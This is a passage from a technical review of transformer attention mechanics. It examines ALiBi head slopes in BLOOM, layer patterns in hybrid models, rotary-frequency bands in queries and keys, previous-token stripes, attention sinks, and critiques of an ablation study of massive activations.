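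Retraining BLOOM with a different set of slopes would help, but reordering the same slopes wouldn't help much, since that only relabels the heads. Schröder and colleagues trained small models with slopes between about 0.17 and 0.68, all steeper than the slope at which BLOOM's band begins. On the simpler reading, those models should have few heads fixed on the first token, at least in long prompts, but the experiment measured retrieval and benchmark scores, not sinks.

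### What same-numbered heads in different layers share

Schallon also found that changes seemed to spread between heads with the same number. After the repairs, some untouched heads drifted, meaning the share of attention they gave the first token changed. In one run, the four frozen heads numbered 15 had a mean drift of 0.083 after three epochs and 0.154 after fifteen. Schallon's explanation is that heads with the same number read the same slice of the query-key-value projection in every layer.

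Head 15 in layer 10 and head 15 in layer 11 share only a slope. Each layer has its own projection, so the two heads occupy the same rows of different matrices, and both read the whole residual stream. Swapping heads 3 and 15 in layer 10, along with their slopes, would leave layer 11's input unchanged, so sharing a number cannot give one head 15 a preferential path to the next.

Slope might still make some heads more sensitive than others, but the evidence is thin. Schallon classes heads 13 as spreading and heads 9 as stable, although drift rose by about half in both, from 0.046 to 0.070 and from 0.034 to 0.051. Heads 12 also count as stable, although their drift rose from 0.007 to 0.019. Heads 14, whose slope lies between those of heads 13 and 15, reportedly didn't spread at all. Each of these columns has only two to four heads, so these differences could easily be noise.

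In some models, same-numbered heads share more than a slope. Zamba2, a hybrid language model, reuses two attention blocks at several depths, so same-numbered heads in layers that use the same block have largely the same weights. A pattern that repeats at the same head number across these layers would be unsurprising.

### Can the collapsed heads be repaired?

To test whether the collapsed heads were wasted capacity, Schallon gave them new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero, and trained only those heads on a small corpus. Two rounds raised the number of healthy heads in BLOOM-1b7 from 242 to 379 of 384. Training collapsed heads for 15 epochs without first randomising them recovered none.

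Here a head is called "healthy" mainly because it gives the first token no more than half its attention. A freshly randomised head would probably pass this test before any training, because it has no learned preference for that token. The count therefore shows that the sink didn't re-form during a short training run. Counting the healthy heads immediately after randomisation as well would show how much the training contributed.

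The effect on prediction was mixed. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, moved as follows in Schallon's tests:

| Model | Training text | 12 unrelated prompts | Web text (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLOOM-1b7 | 16.99 | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Repaired on a curated corpus | 15.10 | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired on web text | 20.80 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

The training figure in the last row is for a different corpus, so it isn't comparable with the other two. Each repaired model improved on text like its training data and got worse on other text. Schallon interprets this as specialisation, which is plausible, but ordinary fine-tuning of the same number of weights could have the same effect. A further experiment makes the fine-tuning explanation more likely. Schallon also randomised and retrained head 5 in each of 18 layers, and 14 of those heads had been healthy. Training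 perplexity dropped further, to 12.70, before rising again as the model memorised the small corpus. If retraining healthy heads also helps, the gain from retraining collapsed heads is weak evidence that they were broken.

The experiment also does not show what the original heads did. Schallon calls them dormant, but a head that attends mostly to the first token on one prompt may be active on another. One head in Llama-2-7B, for example, is active on code but not on Wikipedia text.

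### Blind heads and useful heads

Steep slopes also make attention weights underflow at shorter distances. The exponential in softmax rounds to exactly zero below an exponent of about −92 in the 16-bit format bf16, or −103 in 32-bit arithmetic. Schröder and colleagues point out that a penalty growing with distance must eventually cross this threshold, beyond which the head gives tokens no weight. Using a slightly stricter limit of −87.3, where the formats begin to lose precision, they calculate that head 0 of BLOOM-560M reaches it at a distance of 124 tokens and head 15 at 22,358. For a query at position 2,048, about 36% of the attention entries in a 16-head layer underflow if the learned scores are all zero. Measurements on BLOOM and two other ALiBi models closely followed the calculated curve.

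An attention plot of a steep head will therefore show a sharp edge and nothing beyond it. This pattern is built in and apparently harmless. Schröder and colleagues trained 148-million-parameter models with the penalty capped to stop it from causing underflow. These models scored 0.76 at retrieving a passkey within the training length, against 0.80 without the cap, a difference well within the variation between runs. At finding a fact in a longer document, they scored 0.64, against 0.65 without the cap.

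They also tested directly whether head numbers matter in an ALiBi model, by disabling the head with a given number in all 30 layers at once. Their models have nine heads per layer, listed here by slope. The first two columns use a scale from 0 to 1 and cover distances within the training length. The third is an average benchmark score.

| Head disabled in every layer | Passkey | Fact in a document | Language benchmarks |
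|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.65 | 53.9 |
| Steepest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.8 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.60 | 51.1 |
| Second shallowest | 0.02 | 0.00 | 49.7 |
| Shallowest | 0.34 | 0.07 | 51.3 |

This experiment removes 30 heads with the same slope, whereas in ordinary attention the 30 heads would have nothing in common. The results differ enormously depending on which slope is removed. The model depends on heads at both ends of the range, but removing the second-shallowest heads did more damage than removing the shallowest. At these shallow slopes, BLOOM's heads attend mainly to the first token. The two findings come from different models, but they make it risky to assume that BLOOM's shallow heads do nothing. Disabling those heads during a retrieval task would settle the question.

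In a third study, *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) examined what heads with different slopes attend to. They trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer and slopes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. They then averaged the attention from verbs to their subjects and objects, and from pronouns to the words they refer to, across ten English stories annotated for grammar. The steeper a head's slope, the more it attended to subjects and objects. For pronouns, attention to the words they refer to was about equal in the 1/4 and 1/16 heads in the first layer, and highest in the 1/16 head in the second. Clark and colleagues take this as support for the idea that varied slopes help a model track different kinds of dependency.

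How much of this would appear without any learning? If all query-key scores are equal and the context is long, a head with slope $m$ gives a token $d$ places back a weight of $(1-e^{-m})e^{-md}$:

| Slope | 2 tokens back | 16 tokens back | 64 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 13.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1/16 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 1/64 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1/256 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The steepest head gives the most attention at short distances, and the 1/16 head gives the most between about 7 and 29 tokens. Verbs tend to be close to their subjects and objects, and pronouns further from what they refer to, so the slopes alone could produce the same ranking. Finding learned specialisation would require comparing the attention on true dependencies with the attention on other words at the same distance. Another of the study's experiments is better evidence for varied slopes. In it,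 the model with mixed slopes predicted human reading times better than any of the models that gave all heads the same slope.

### Layers that differ by design

Layers act in sequence, so swapping two of them generally changes what the model computes. A layer number therefore has a meaning that a head number lacks. This meaning doesn't carry over easily between models, because layer 20 is near the end of one model and in the first third of another. In many recent models, the layer number also indicates a layer's position in a repeating design.

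The clearest cases are models with attention in only some layers. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) gives the layouts of two model families. RecurrentGemma-2B repeats two recurrent layers and one attention layer eight times, then ends with two more recurrent layers. Counting from zero, its attention heads are in layers 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 23. Jamba-Mini has 32 layers but attention only in layers 3, 11, 19 and 27. A chart of attention heads by depth will have stripes in both models, regardless of what they learned.

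Other designs vary the type of attention from layer to layer. Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers, which attend only to recent tokens, for every full-attention layer. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Gemma 4 and MiMo-V2 among the newer models with such a mix. It lists Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 among those that combine full attention with linear attention, which needs less computation and stores the past in a fixed amount of memory. Some of these models also drop rotary encoding from their full-attention layers.

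Layers can encode position differently even when they all use rotary encoding. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) describes how Gemma 4 uses only the fastest quarter of the rotary frequencies in its full-attention layers. The study's own models rotate 64 coordinates with a base of 100 in their full-attention layers, and use a base of 10,000 in their sliding-window layers. This difference alone may make plots of query coordinates alternate between layers.

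*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) found that layers without rotary encoding can still represent the distance between tokens, because earlier local layers have already mixed information from neighbouring tokens into each vector. A head that attends by distance in such a layer is therefore using learned information from the local layers, and its behaviour is not evidence of a readout error.

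### Where long-range heads fall

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examined two versions of Qwen3-30B, which use full attention in every layer, and found that the heads that retrieve information from far back in the context were almost entirely in the second half of the layers. Such heads can therefore be concentrated in late layers without an alternating design.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) removed heads one at a time and measured accuracy at looking up a value in a list of 20 key-value pairs. The most important heads clustered in the upper layers of plain transformers and around the shared-attention layers of the Zamba2 hybrids. The hybrids learned this pattern in training, though the architecture favored it by giving attention layers an advantage at exact lookup. The pattern wasn't guaranteed, because the recurrent layers also have heads and the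 test included them.

In models that mix sliding-window and full attention, the design partly determines which layers can contain long-range heads. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, of which only layers 5, 11, 17 and so on up to 59 have full attention. The others have a window of 1,024 tokens, so none of their heads can read a fact 3,000 tokens back. A finding that all the heads reading at that distance are in every sixth layer would therefore describe the attention mask. Training determines which of the ten full-attention layers contain them.

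*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) maps these heads in Gemma 3, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3, using prompts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. It scores each head by how strongly the head pushes the model towards the right answer when reading the relevant passage. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in late layers in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3, and more spread out in Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The paper compares heads by depth, but only five of the last 31 layers in Gemma-3-27B have full attention, so a late concentration there could involve far fewer layers than in Qwen3. Sorting the heads by layer type and then comparing depths among full-attention layers only would separate the effect of depth from that of layer type.

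Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of depth by mixing head types within each layer. They trained models of 376 and 776 million parameters in which some heads in each layer had no rotary encoding and the rest had rotary, sliding-window or linear attention. The rotary-free heads contributed more to finding relevant tokens, though their attention was spread coarsely, while the other heads' attention was more concentrated. In the version that combined rotary and rotary-free heads, both kinds could attend to the whole 4,096-token training context, so the mask can't explain the difference in their roles. That difference is better described as an architecture-shaped function. The boundary between the two groups also shifted with their proportions, which suggests that a head's role depends partly on what the other heads do.

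This design is a second exception to the rule that head numbers are arbitrary. The designers choose which slots in a layer lack rotary encoding, and a head can trade places only with another of the same type. If every layer uses the same slots, the rotary-free heads will occupy the same band of head numbers throughout the model, much as BLOOM's shallow heads do.

Heads that attend only to nearby tokens may still matter for long-range tasks, because one head can copy information a few hundred tokens forward and a head in the next layer can copy it further. Schröder and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the depth of their ALiBi models while keeping the number of parameters roughly constant. Passkey retrieval within the training length scored 0.58 with 15 layers, 0.80 with 30 and 0.91 with 45, although scores on the other retrieval tests did not rise steadily. Ablating a sliding-window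 head could therefore damage retrieval at 3,000 tokens even though the head never attends that far back, so it would be a mistake to call it a long-range head on that evidence.

Comparing two trained models rarely shows that a layer pattern caused a finding. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether its attention results in Gemma-3-4B came from the model's mix of sliding-window and full-attention layers by repeating the tests on Llama-3-8B, which uses full attention in every layer. As the paper acknowledges, the models also differ in size, training data and tokenisation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the layer pattern. Within Gemma, an analyst can at least compare each full-attention layer with the neighbouring sliding-window layers, which are at nearly the same depth and had the same training.

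## Bands in queries and keys that rotary encoding produces

In many models with rotary encoding, a few query and key coordinates hold much larger values than the rest. They are the same coordinates in head after head, so they appear as bands in a plot of the whole model. Rotary encoding gives each pair of coordinates its own frequency before training starts, so the coordinates are not interchangeable. Without it, such bands would be surprising, since nothing would favour coordinate 12 over coordinate 40 throughout a model.

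### The cosine that each pair contributes

Take pair $i$ of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$. Before rotation, the query's two coordinates form an arrow at some angle $\alpha$, and the key's form an arrow at angle $\beta$. Rotary encoding turns the arrows to $\alpha+m\theta_i$ and $\beta+n\theta_i$ without changing their lengths. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Writing $\Delta=m-n$ for the distance and $\psi_i=\beta-\alpha$ for the starting angle, the pair therefore adds

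$$\|q_i\|\,\|k_i\|\cos(\psi_i-\Delta\,\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=b^{-2i/r}$$

to the unscaled score. This is the background section's formula with the number of rotary coordinates $r$ in place of the head width, so that it also covers models that rotate only part of each head. The angle $\psi_i$ runs from query to key, the opposite direction to the earlier angle, because Jonasson states the bounds below that way. (Jonasson's printed formula has a plus sign inside the cosine, but the bounds and the examples only work with a minus.)

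The contribution peaks at a distance of $\psi_i/\theta_i$ and again every $2\pi/\theta_i$ tokens.

### Pairs too slow to complete a turn

A fast pair gives the same score to a nearby token and to one a full turn further back. A pair that never completes a turn within the context has no such repeats, so it can lower the scores of all distant tokens together. If $\psi_i$ lies between $\pi$ and $2\pi$, the contribution falls with distance until the two arrows point in opposite directions, then rises, returning to its starting value at a distance of $2(\psi_i-\pi)/\theta_i$.

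Jonasson defines a "rotary offset feature" as a pair whose contribution, computed from the head's average query and key, stays below its starting value all the way to the context length $N$. For that, $N\theta_i$ must be less than $2(\psi_i-\pi)$. Since $\psi_i$ can't exceed $2\pi$, there are two bounds:

$$\theta_i<\frac{2\pi}{N},\qquad \psi_i>\pi+\frac{N\theta_i}{2}$$

At short range, a slowly rotating pair adds a nearly constant offset to the scores, which has little effect on the softmax output. In one Phi-1 head that Jonasson examined, pair 12 contributes about −35 at distance zero. Leaving it out shifts the score curve up for the first 50 tokens or so without changing its shape. At some larger distances, the faster pairs return close to their starting angles and would together bring the score close to its starting value, but by then pair 12 has lowered the total substantially.

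Phi-1 has 32 rotary coordinates, which form 16 pairs, and uses a base of 10,000. Its context is 2,048 tokens, so the frequency bound is $2\pi/2048 \approx 0.00307$ radians per token.

| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens per turn | Turns in 2,048 tokens | Smallest allowed $\psi_i$ (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00316 | 1,987 | 1.03 | none |
| 11 | 0.00178 | 3,533 | 0.58 | 4.96 |
| 12 | 0.00100 | 6,283 | 0.33 | 4.17 |
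| 13 | 0.00056 | 11,173 | 0.18 | 3.72 |
| 14 | 0.00032 | 19,869 | 0.10 | 3.47 |
| 15 | 0.00018 | 35,333 | 0.06 | 3.32 |

The formula gives pair 10 a total rotation of 6.48 radians, only 3% above the $2\pi$ cutoff. (Jonasson gives 6.38, which is also above it.) The longest average keys in Phi-1 get much longer between pairs 10 and 11, where the cutoff falls. The bands centre on pair 12, and they look like two because of the split-half layout described earlier.

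For Llama-2-7B, with 128 rotary coordinates, a base of 10,000 and a context of 4,096 tokens, the bound is 0.00153 radians per token. Pair 45 rotates slightly faster, at 0.00154, and completes a full turn in 4,080 tokens, 16 fewer than the context length. Pair 46 takes 4,712 tokens, so 18 of the 64 pairs qualify, from pair 46 to pair 63.

### How well the bounds fit

Jonasson counted a pair in a given head as an outlier if the head's average key was longer than a threshold in that pair. With a threshold of 6, the bounds caught these shares of the outliers:

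| Model | Pairs below the frequency bound | Outliers | Caught by the frequency bound | Caught by the angle bound | Angle bound relaxed by 0.1 radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |

If large keys fell on pairs at random, the frequency bound would catch about 30% of them. The angle bound would catch about 10%, because it allows only about a third of the circle within those pairs. Both do far better than chance, and at a threshold of 9 the frequency bound catches at least 99% in every model. The DeepSeek count represents only 40 separate outliers, because the table counts each rotary key once for each of the 16 query heads that share it.

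Recall can also be high when most slow pairs don't have large values. Phi-1 has 3,840 combinations of a head and a qualifying pair across its 768 heads, and only about 16% of them are outliers at the lowest threshold.

The frequency bound has to be applied with the right context length. Jonasson lists 163,840 tokens for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but at the model's original frequencies even the slowest pair would turn three and a half times over that distance, so no pair would qualify. The 28% in the table fits a context of 4,096 tokens, the length before DeepSeek extended it by slowing the low frequencies.

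Llama-3.1-8B raises the same problem. With unscaled frequencies, the first qualifying pair is 35 for the original 8,192-token context and 49 for the final 131,072-token context. The released model divides its slowest frequencies by eight, and with those the first qualifying pair is 39. Barbero and colleagues reported that the high-norm bands in this model start at about pair 40. In Gemma 7B, they reported a starting frequency that corresponds to about pair 102 of 128, and the bound for its 8,192-token context gives pair 100. They read both starting points off plots and weren't testing Jonasson's bound, so the agreement is good independent support for it.

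### Evidence that rotary encoding is the cause

Barbero and colleagues plotted the average length of every pair in the queries, keys and values of Gemma 7B, layer by layer. The queries and keys had bands among the slowly rotating pairs in every layer, while the values, which aren't rotated, had none. They found the same in Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern in Gemma's queries barely changed between Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic, so it doesn't come from a particular kind of text.

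The comparison with values is weakened by the layer plots' averaging over all the heads, since a value coordinate that was large in one head and small in the others wouldn't show up. The plots do show that the heads have no large value coordinate *in common*, as expected if only rotation distinguishes one coordinate from another. Phi-1 would allow a closer comparison, since half the coordinates in each of its queries and keys don't rotate, but Jonasson left the non-rotating half out of the analysis.

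Rotary encoding produces the bands only with training. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) measured the squared size of each pair's contribution to the attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random weights, it was almost uniform across the frequencies. After training, most of it was in a narrow range of slowly rotating pairs, and this range was much the same for general instructions and school mathematics problems. Because the bands don't appear with random weights, they fail the test for a built-in pattern. According to *LeRoPE* (2026), earlier work found that the bands emerge early in pretraining and that their location depends on both the base and the training length.

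The best evidence comes from retraining with different settings, the test that the background section described as usually too expensive. Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, trained three models of 380 million parameters, each with 32 rotary pairs per head. They removed one pair's contribution from the scores at a time and measured how far the attention weights moved. They also tried leaving the pair in place but unrotated, which isolates the effect of position. A band of pairs stood out in each model:

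| Base | Training length | First pair that never completes a turn | Observed band | Tokens per turn in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,048 | 21 | 21–22 | 2,650–3,533 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,048 | 14 | 14–15 | 2,650–4,080 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 23 | near 24 | 6,283 |

Changing the base moved the band by seven pairs but left it at nearly the same number of tokens per turn. Doubling the training length moved it to a slower frequency. The third column is Jonasson's frequency bound, and the band starts at or just past it each time. However, these bands mark the pairs that attention depends on most, which may not be the pairs with the largest values. Each setting also had only one model. Shi and colleagues add that commercial models, whose makers often extend the context late in training, can have several bands that vary with depth.

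Context length may be a stand-in for the length of dependencies in the training data. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie trained small two-layer models on synthetic sequences, all 4,096 tokens long, made of blocks whose tokens shared a hidden value. As they increased the block length $B$ from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency in use fell roughly as $3.02/B$. Jonasson's bound was the same for all of these models, so it can't explain the shift. In Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie's theory, if relevant information lies at most $W$ tokens back, the most useful frequency is $\pi/W$, which makes half a turn over that distance. In ordinary text, longer training sequences also contain longer dependencies, so the two explanations mostly predict the same thing. For Phi-1, the fastest pair that makes no more than half a turn in 2,048 tokens is pair 12, the centre of the band. This match could be a coincidence, since natural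 language mixes dependencies of many lengths and the theorem covers only one length at a time.

The bands are therefore learned, and the frequency grid and the training data together determine their location. To call them an architecture-shaped function, we would also need evidence that the model uses the large values, which the next section covers.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Fast pairs produce a different pattern. If a head's queries were all identical and its keys were all identical, the lengths and starting angles in the cosine formula would be the same for every pair of tokens, so the score would depend only on the distance between them. Every token would attend most strongly to the token a fixed number of places back, producing a diagonal stripe in the attention plot.

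A head can put the stripe one token back by using a key that equals its query turned by one position, so that $\psi_i=\theta_i$ and every cosine peaks at a distance of 1. A single pair isn't enough, even the fastest. That pair turns one radian per token, and 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so the token 45 places back would score 0.9998 times as much as the previous token. In Llama-2-7B, the three fastest pairs, with equal lengths, would together score 3 on the previous token and 1.9 on the token 45 places back. The slowest pair doesn't help, because its contributions to the tokens one and two places back differ by less than one part in a hundred million.

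*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that real heads come close to this construction. The paper examined heads with stripes fewer than five tokens back in Gemma 7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads had on average more than 90% of their squared length along a single direction before rotation. The residual-stream vectors that these heads read varied far more. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings share a common direction, and the query and key matrices pick it out. In Qwen, the queries or keys align because the model adds a large constant to each one.

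Cheng and colleagues then left about six pairs unrotated in the fast, middle or slow third of the frequencies. The stripes weakened most when the unrotated pairs were fast and least when they were slow. The stripes also persisted on prompts of 6,000 random tokens, where most of the heads kept more than half of their usual weight on the stripe and many put more on it than usual.

Cheng and colleagues' random prompts show that the stripes don't depend on what the text says. They don't show that the stripes are intrinsic to the architecture, as the paper concludes, because they change the text but keep the trained weights. Barbero and colleagues proved that if queries and keys are independent random vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance, so rotation produces a stripe only with suitable queries and keys. Cheng and colleagues' own theorem shows that a simplified two-layer model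 learns a stripe by gradient descent if its token embeddings share a common component and its frequencies satisfy certain conditions.

Rotary encoding is still essential to the first-layer versions. Barbero and colleagues give a short proof that a single head with no position information can't reliably attend to the previous token. If a prompt is a start token followed by the same word twice, the two copies have the same key, so neither can get more than half of the last token's attention. A head in a later layer might avoid this limit by using position information from earlier layers. So stripes are learned patterns whose form depends on rotary encoding.

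### When to call it a previous-token head

Whether a head gets the name depends heavily on the threshold. Cheng and colleagues count a head if its average weight on the token a given distance back is at least 0.1, measured on 500 long prompts cut to 6,000 tokens. Uniform attention would give the previous token about 0.001, so 0.1 is well above chance, but a head can qualify while putting 90% of its attention elsewhere. Because the weight is an average, a head also scores 0.1 if it attends fully to the previous token at one position in ten and ignores it at the rest.

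*WavePrune* (2026) defines a previous-token head more strictly, requiring an attention weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ on the previous token at a fraction of at least $1-\eta$ of positions. With both tolerances at 0.1, the head must put at least 90% of its attention on the previous token at nine or more positions out of ten. Neither of the heads just described would pass, nor would Gemma's apostrophe head from the background section, which attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe. Calling it a previous-token head would omit that condition, which is the more interesting part of its behavior.

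Long-distance stripes call for even more caution. Cheng and colleagues also report them more than 1,000 tokens back, with average weights of around 0.001, but uniform attention over 6,000 tokens would give about 0.0004 at that distance.

The evidence for the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma's first layer looks sound by comparison. For the seven tokens they tabulate, the previous token's scaled score exceeds the current token's by at least 10, so the previous token gets more than 20,000 times the attention weight. This supports the claim about where the head attends, but without evidence from the head's output and from ablation, "attends one token back" is still the safer description.

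### Why the first token becomes a sink

Jonasson proposes that slow pairs also create attention sinks. In the Phi-1 head described above, the average query and key in pair 12 point in such different directions that their product stays negative over the whole context. Only two of the prompt's more than 800 tokens had keys that pointed the other way and gave a positive product. These tokens, an end-of-text marker at position 0 and the first line break at position 204, were the head's two sinks.

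The apostrophe head in Gemma works the same way. Barbero and colleagues give the query and key coordinates for one slow pair, which contributes −85.5 to the unscaled score of an ordinary token and +24.9 to that of the start token. After division by $\sqrt{256}$, the gap is 6.9, which multiplies the start token's relative weight by about 1,000. The angle from query to key for ordinary tokens is 4.06 radians, just above the minimum of 3.98 that Jonasson's bound gives for that pair. By the cosine formula, the start token's contribution would stay positive throughout Gemma's 8,192-token context and turn negative at about 11,000 tokens.

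This explains how a head can pick out a sink, but not why the first token's key is so different. Ruscio (2025) argues that rotary encoding singles the token out because position 0 gets no rotation and so provides a stable target. But rotary encoding affects scores only through the distance between tokens, so adding 100 to every position would rotate the first token and leave every score unchanged.

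Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested the competing explanations in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), using five trained models and 64-token passages with no start marker. In one experiment, they rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. In another, they left the rotation unchanged and forced token 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as the causal mask always forces the first token to do. The table gives the share of heads whose average attention weight on the token exceeded 0.3.

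| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, key re-rotated | Token 16, unchanged | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Forcing self-attention in only the first few layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while forcing it in middle or late layers produced almost none. Mistral is the exception in the table because its sink depends mainly on the start marker. When Kiya and colleagues put the marker back and swapped it with token 16, 64% of Mistral's heads used it as a sink in its new place and only 17% used the first token.

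Their explanation is that most tokens receive an average of many value vectors, while a token that attends only to itself receives its own value undiluted. To separate this effect from self-attention itself, they filled prompts with copies of one word, so averaging the values did not change them. Very large residual-stream values, which usually accompany sinks, then appeared at every position in Llama-3.2-3B. When they inserted a different word near the start, the large values and the sinks appeared only at the tokens before it. The results were similar in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, weaker in Mistral and almost absent in Pythia. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, another ICML 2026 paper, also traces sinks to the averaging of values and supports this with experiments that alter the attention mask. Averaging ten independent values with equal weights cuts their variance to a tenth, while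 the first token keeps its full variance because it can attend only to itself.

The re-rotation experiment is good evidence against Ruscio's explanation, since the sinks survived when the first key no longer had its usual rotation. It hardly tests Jonasson's explanation, because it scrambled the fast pairs but barely turned the slow ones. In a 64-token passage, the key can move by at most 63 positions, which turns pair 46 of Llama-2-7B, the fastest of the qualifying pairs, by less than 5 degrees and the slower ones by even less. Kiya and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only the key's position and can't exclude every contribution from rotary encoding.

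The two accounts are compatible if the mask makes the first token's vector unusual and later heads detect it through their slow pairs. Rotary encoding isn't necessary for sinks, since BLOOM uses ALiBi and still has many first-token heads. No one has yet tested whether rotary models depend on slow pairs for their sinks. A direct test in Llama-2-7B would rotate the first token's key by half a turn in pairs 46 to 63, which reverses the sign of their contributions and leaves the other 46 pairs unchanged. If Jonasson's mechanism is the main one, most of the sinks should disappear.

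## Testing whether large rotary values have a function of their own

Models with rotary encoding learn large values in the slowly rotating coordinates of their queries and keys, but that doesn't show what the values are for. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) attribute these "massive values" to rotary encoding. They argue that a model needs them far more for using knowledge from its context (the text of the prompt) than for recalling knowledge stored in its weights. Their experiment produced very large effects but left several explanations open.

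### The definition and the intervention

For one head and one query coordinate, Jin and colleagues square the coordinate's value at every token in the prompt, add up the squares and take the root. If the result is more than five times the average over the head's coordinates, the coordinate counts as massive. They do the same for keys. (Kiya and colleagues use the similar term "massive activations" for large values in the residual stream.)

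To disrupt the massive values, the researchers replaced the largest coordinate of each head, at each prompt token, with the average of the whole query or key tensor. They left the model's generated tokens alone because disrupting those too would have damaged its basic ability to produce language. The need for this precaution suggests that massive values do more than support one kind of knowledge.

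Replacing the largest coordinates in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.9% to 4.0%. On IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 11.0%. In passkey retrieval, where the model has to find a number hidden in repetitive filler, it fell from 100% to 9% in the easiest version and to zero in the two harder ones. Stored knowledge seemed less affected. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 88.2% on questions about the locations of cities, and from 93.5% to 64.0% on questions about art. Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar contrast. Replacing the smallest coordinates changed almost nothing.

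### A control that doesn't match the size

Suppose a head has 128 coordinates, and in both a query and a key, 127 of them are 1 and the last is 8. The average is 1.05, so the last coordinate is massive. It contributes 8 × 8 = 64 to the dot product, and each of the others contributes 1. Jin and colleagues replaced up to 20 of the smallest coordinates at a time, which here would change the score by about 20 at most. In a real head, the smallest coordinates are well below average and contribute even less. A fair control would remove enough ordinary coordinates to change the score as much as the massive one does, which here means 64 of them. If removing them did as much damage as removing the massive one, size alone would explain the result.

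A large contribution isn't necessarily informative. If the massive coordinate added exactly 64 to every token's score, removing it would leave the attention weights unchanged. The damage therefore shows that its contribution differs between tokens, because of their content or their distance. Replacing the coordinate with its average over many tokens would keep its typical size and remove only the differences due to content. Jin and colleagues tried replacing it with the tensor's mean, zero, a minimum and a maximum, none of which does this.

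The control also needs checking. The printed formulas rank coordinates by signed value, so a coordinate of −8 would count among the smallest. If the code does the same, the control removed some massive values without doing any harm, which would count against the claim. In Gemma2-9B, replacing the smallest coordinates with a maximum left GSM8K accuracy at 81.4%, against 81.3% originally. If this was the maximum of the whole tensor, the edit put a new massive value into every head's queries and keys, which should have disturbed the scores badly. Since accuracy barely changed, the edit may not have been applied to the model at all.

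### Correcting for guesses

The stored-knowledge tests all use true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, such as whether Lodz is in the Dominican Republic, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still score about 50% by guessing. Llama-3-8B fell from 49.4 points above chance to 38.2 on Cities, a loss of 23%, and from 43.5 to 14.0 on Art, a loss of 68%.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, disrupted | Above-chance accuracy lost | Same for Gemma2-9B | Same for Qwen2.5-7B |
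|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 23% | 47% | 34% |
| Sports | 95.0% | 74.5% | 46% | 43% | 47% |
| Art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 68% | 47% | 58% |
| Technology | 92.5% | 74.9% | 41% | 29% | 48% |
| Celebrity | 95.0% | 73.0% | 49% | 25% | 52% |

Averaged over the 15 results, the models lost about 44% of their above-chance accuracy, so it's misleading to call the effect on stored knowledge subtle, as Jin and colleagues do. GSM8K has no comparable chance level, and Llama-3-8B lost 95% of its score there. Some contrast therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the raw scores suggest. The individual figures are also rough. Every test except Cities has only 200 questions, and sampling error in the disrupted score alone puts Llama's loss on Art anywhere from about 52% to 83%. (The Technology score of 74.9% can't be exact, because 200 questions give scores in steps of 0.5.)

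### Models that stop answering

IMDB is also a two-way choice, so a model that couldn't read the reviews should still score about 50%, but the disrupted Llama-3-8B scored 11%. In the sample outputs, it sometimes carried on writing the review, and once it garbled its instructions into "I am a helpful movie critic who can help me". Gemma2-9B congratulated the user on wanting to make a film. These outputs suggest that the scores largely reflect a failure to give any valid answer. The same may be true of a small test of three-option puzzles such as "A > B, B > C, what is the relation between A and C?", where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77% to 3%.

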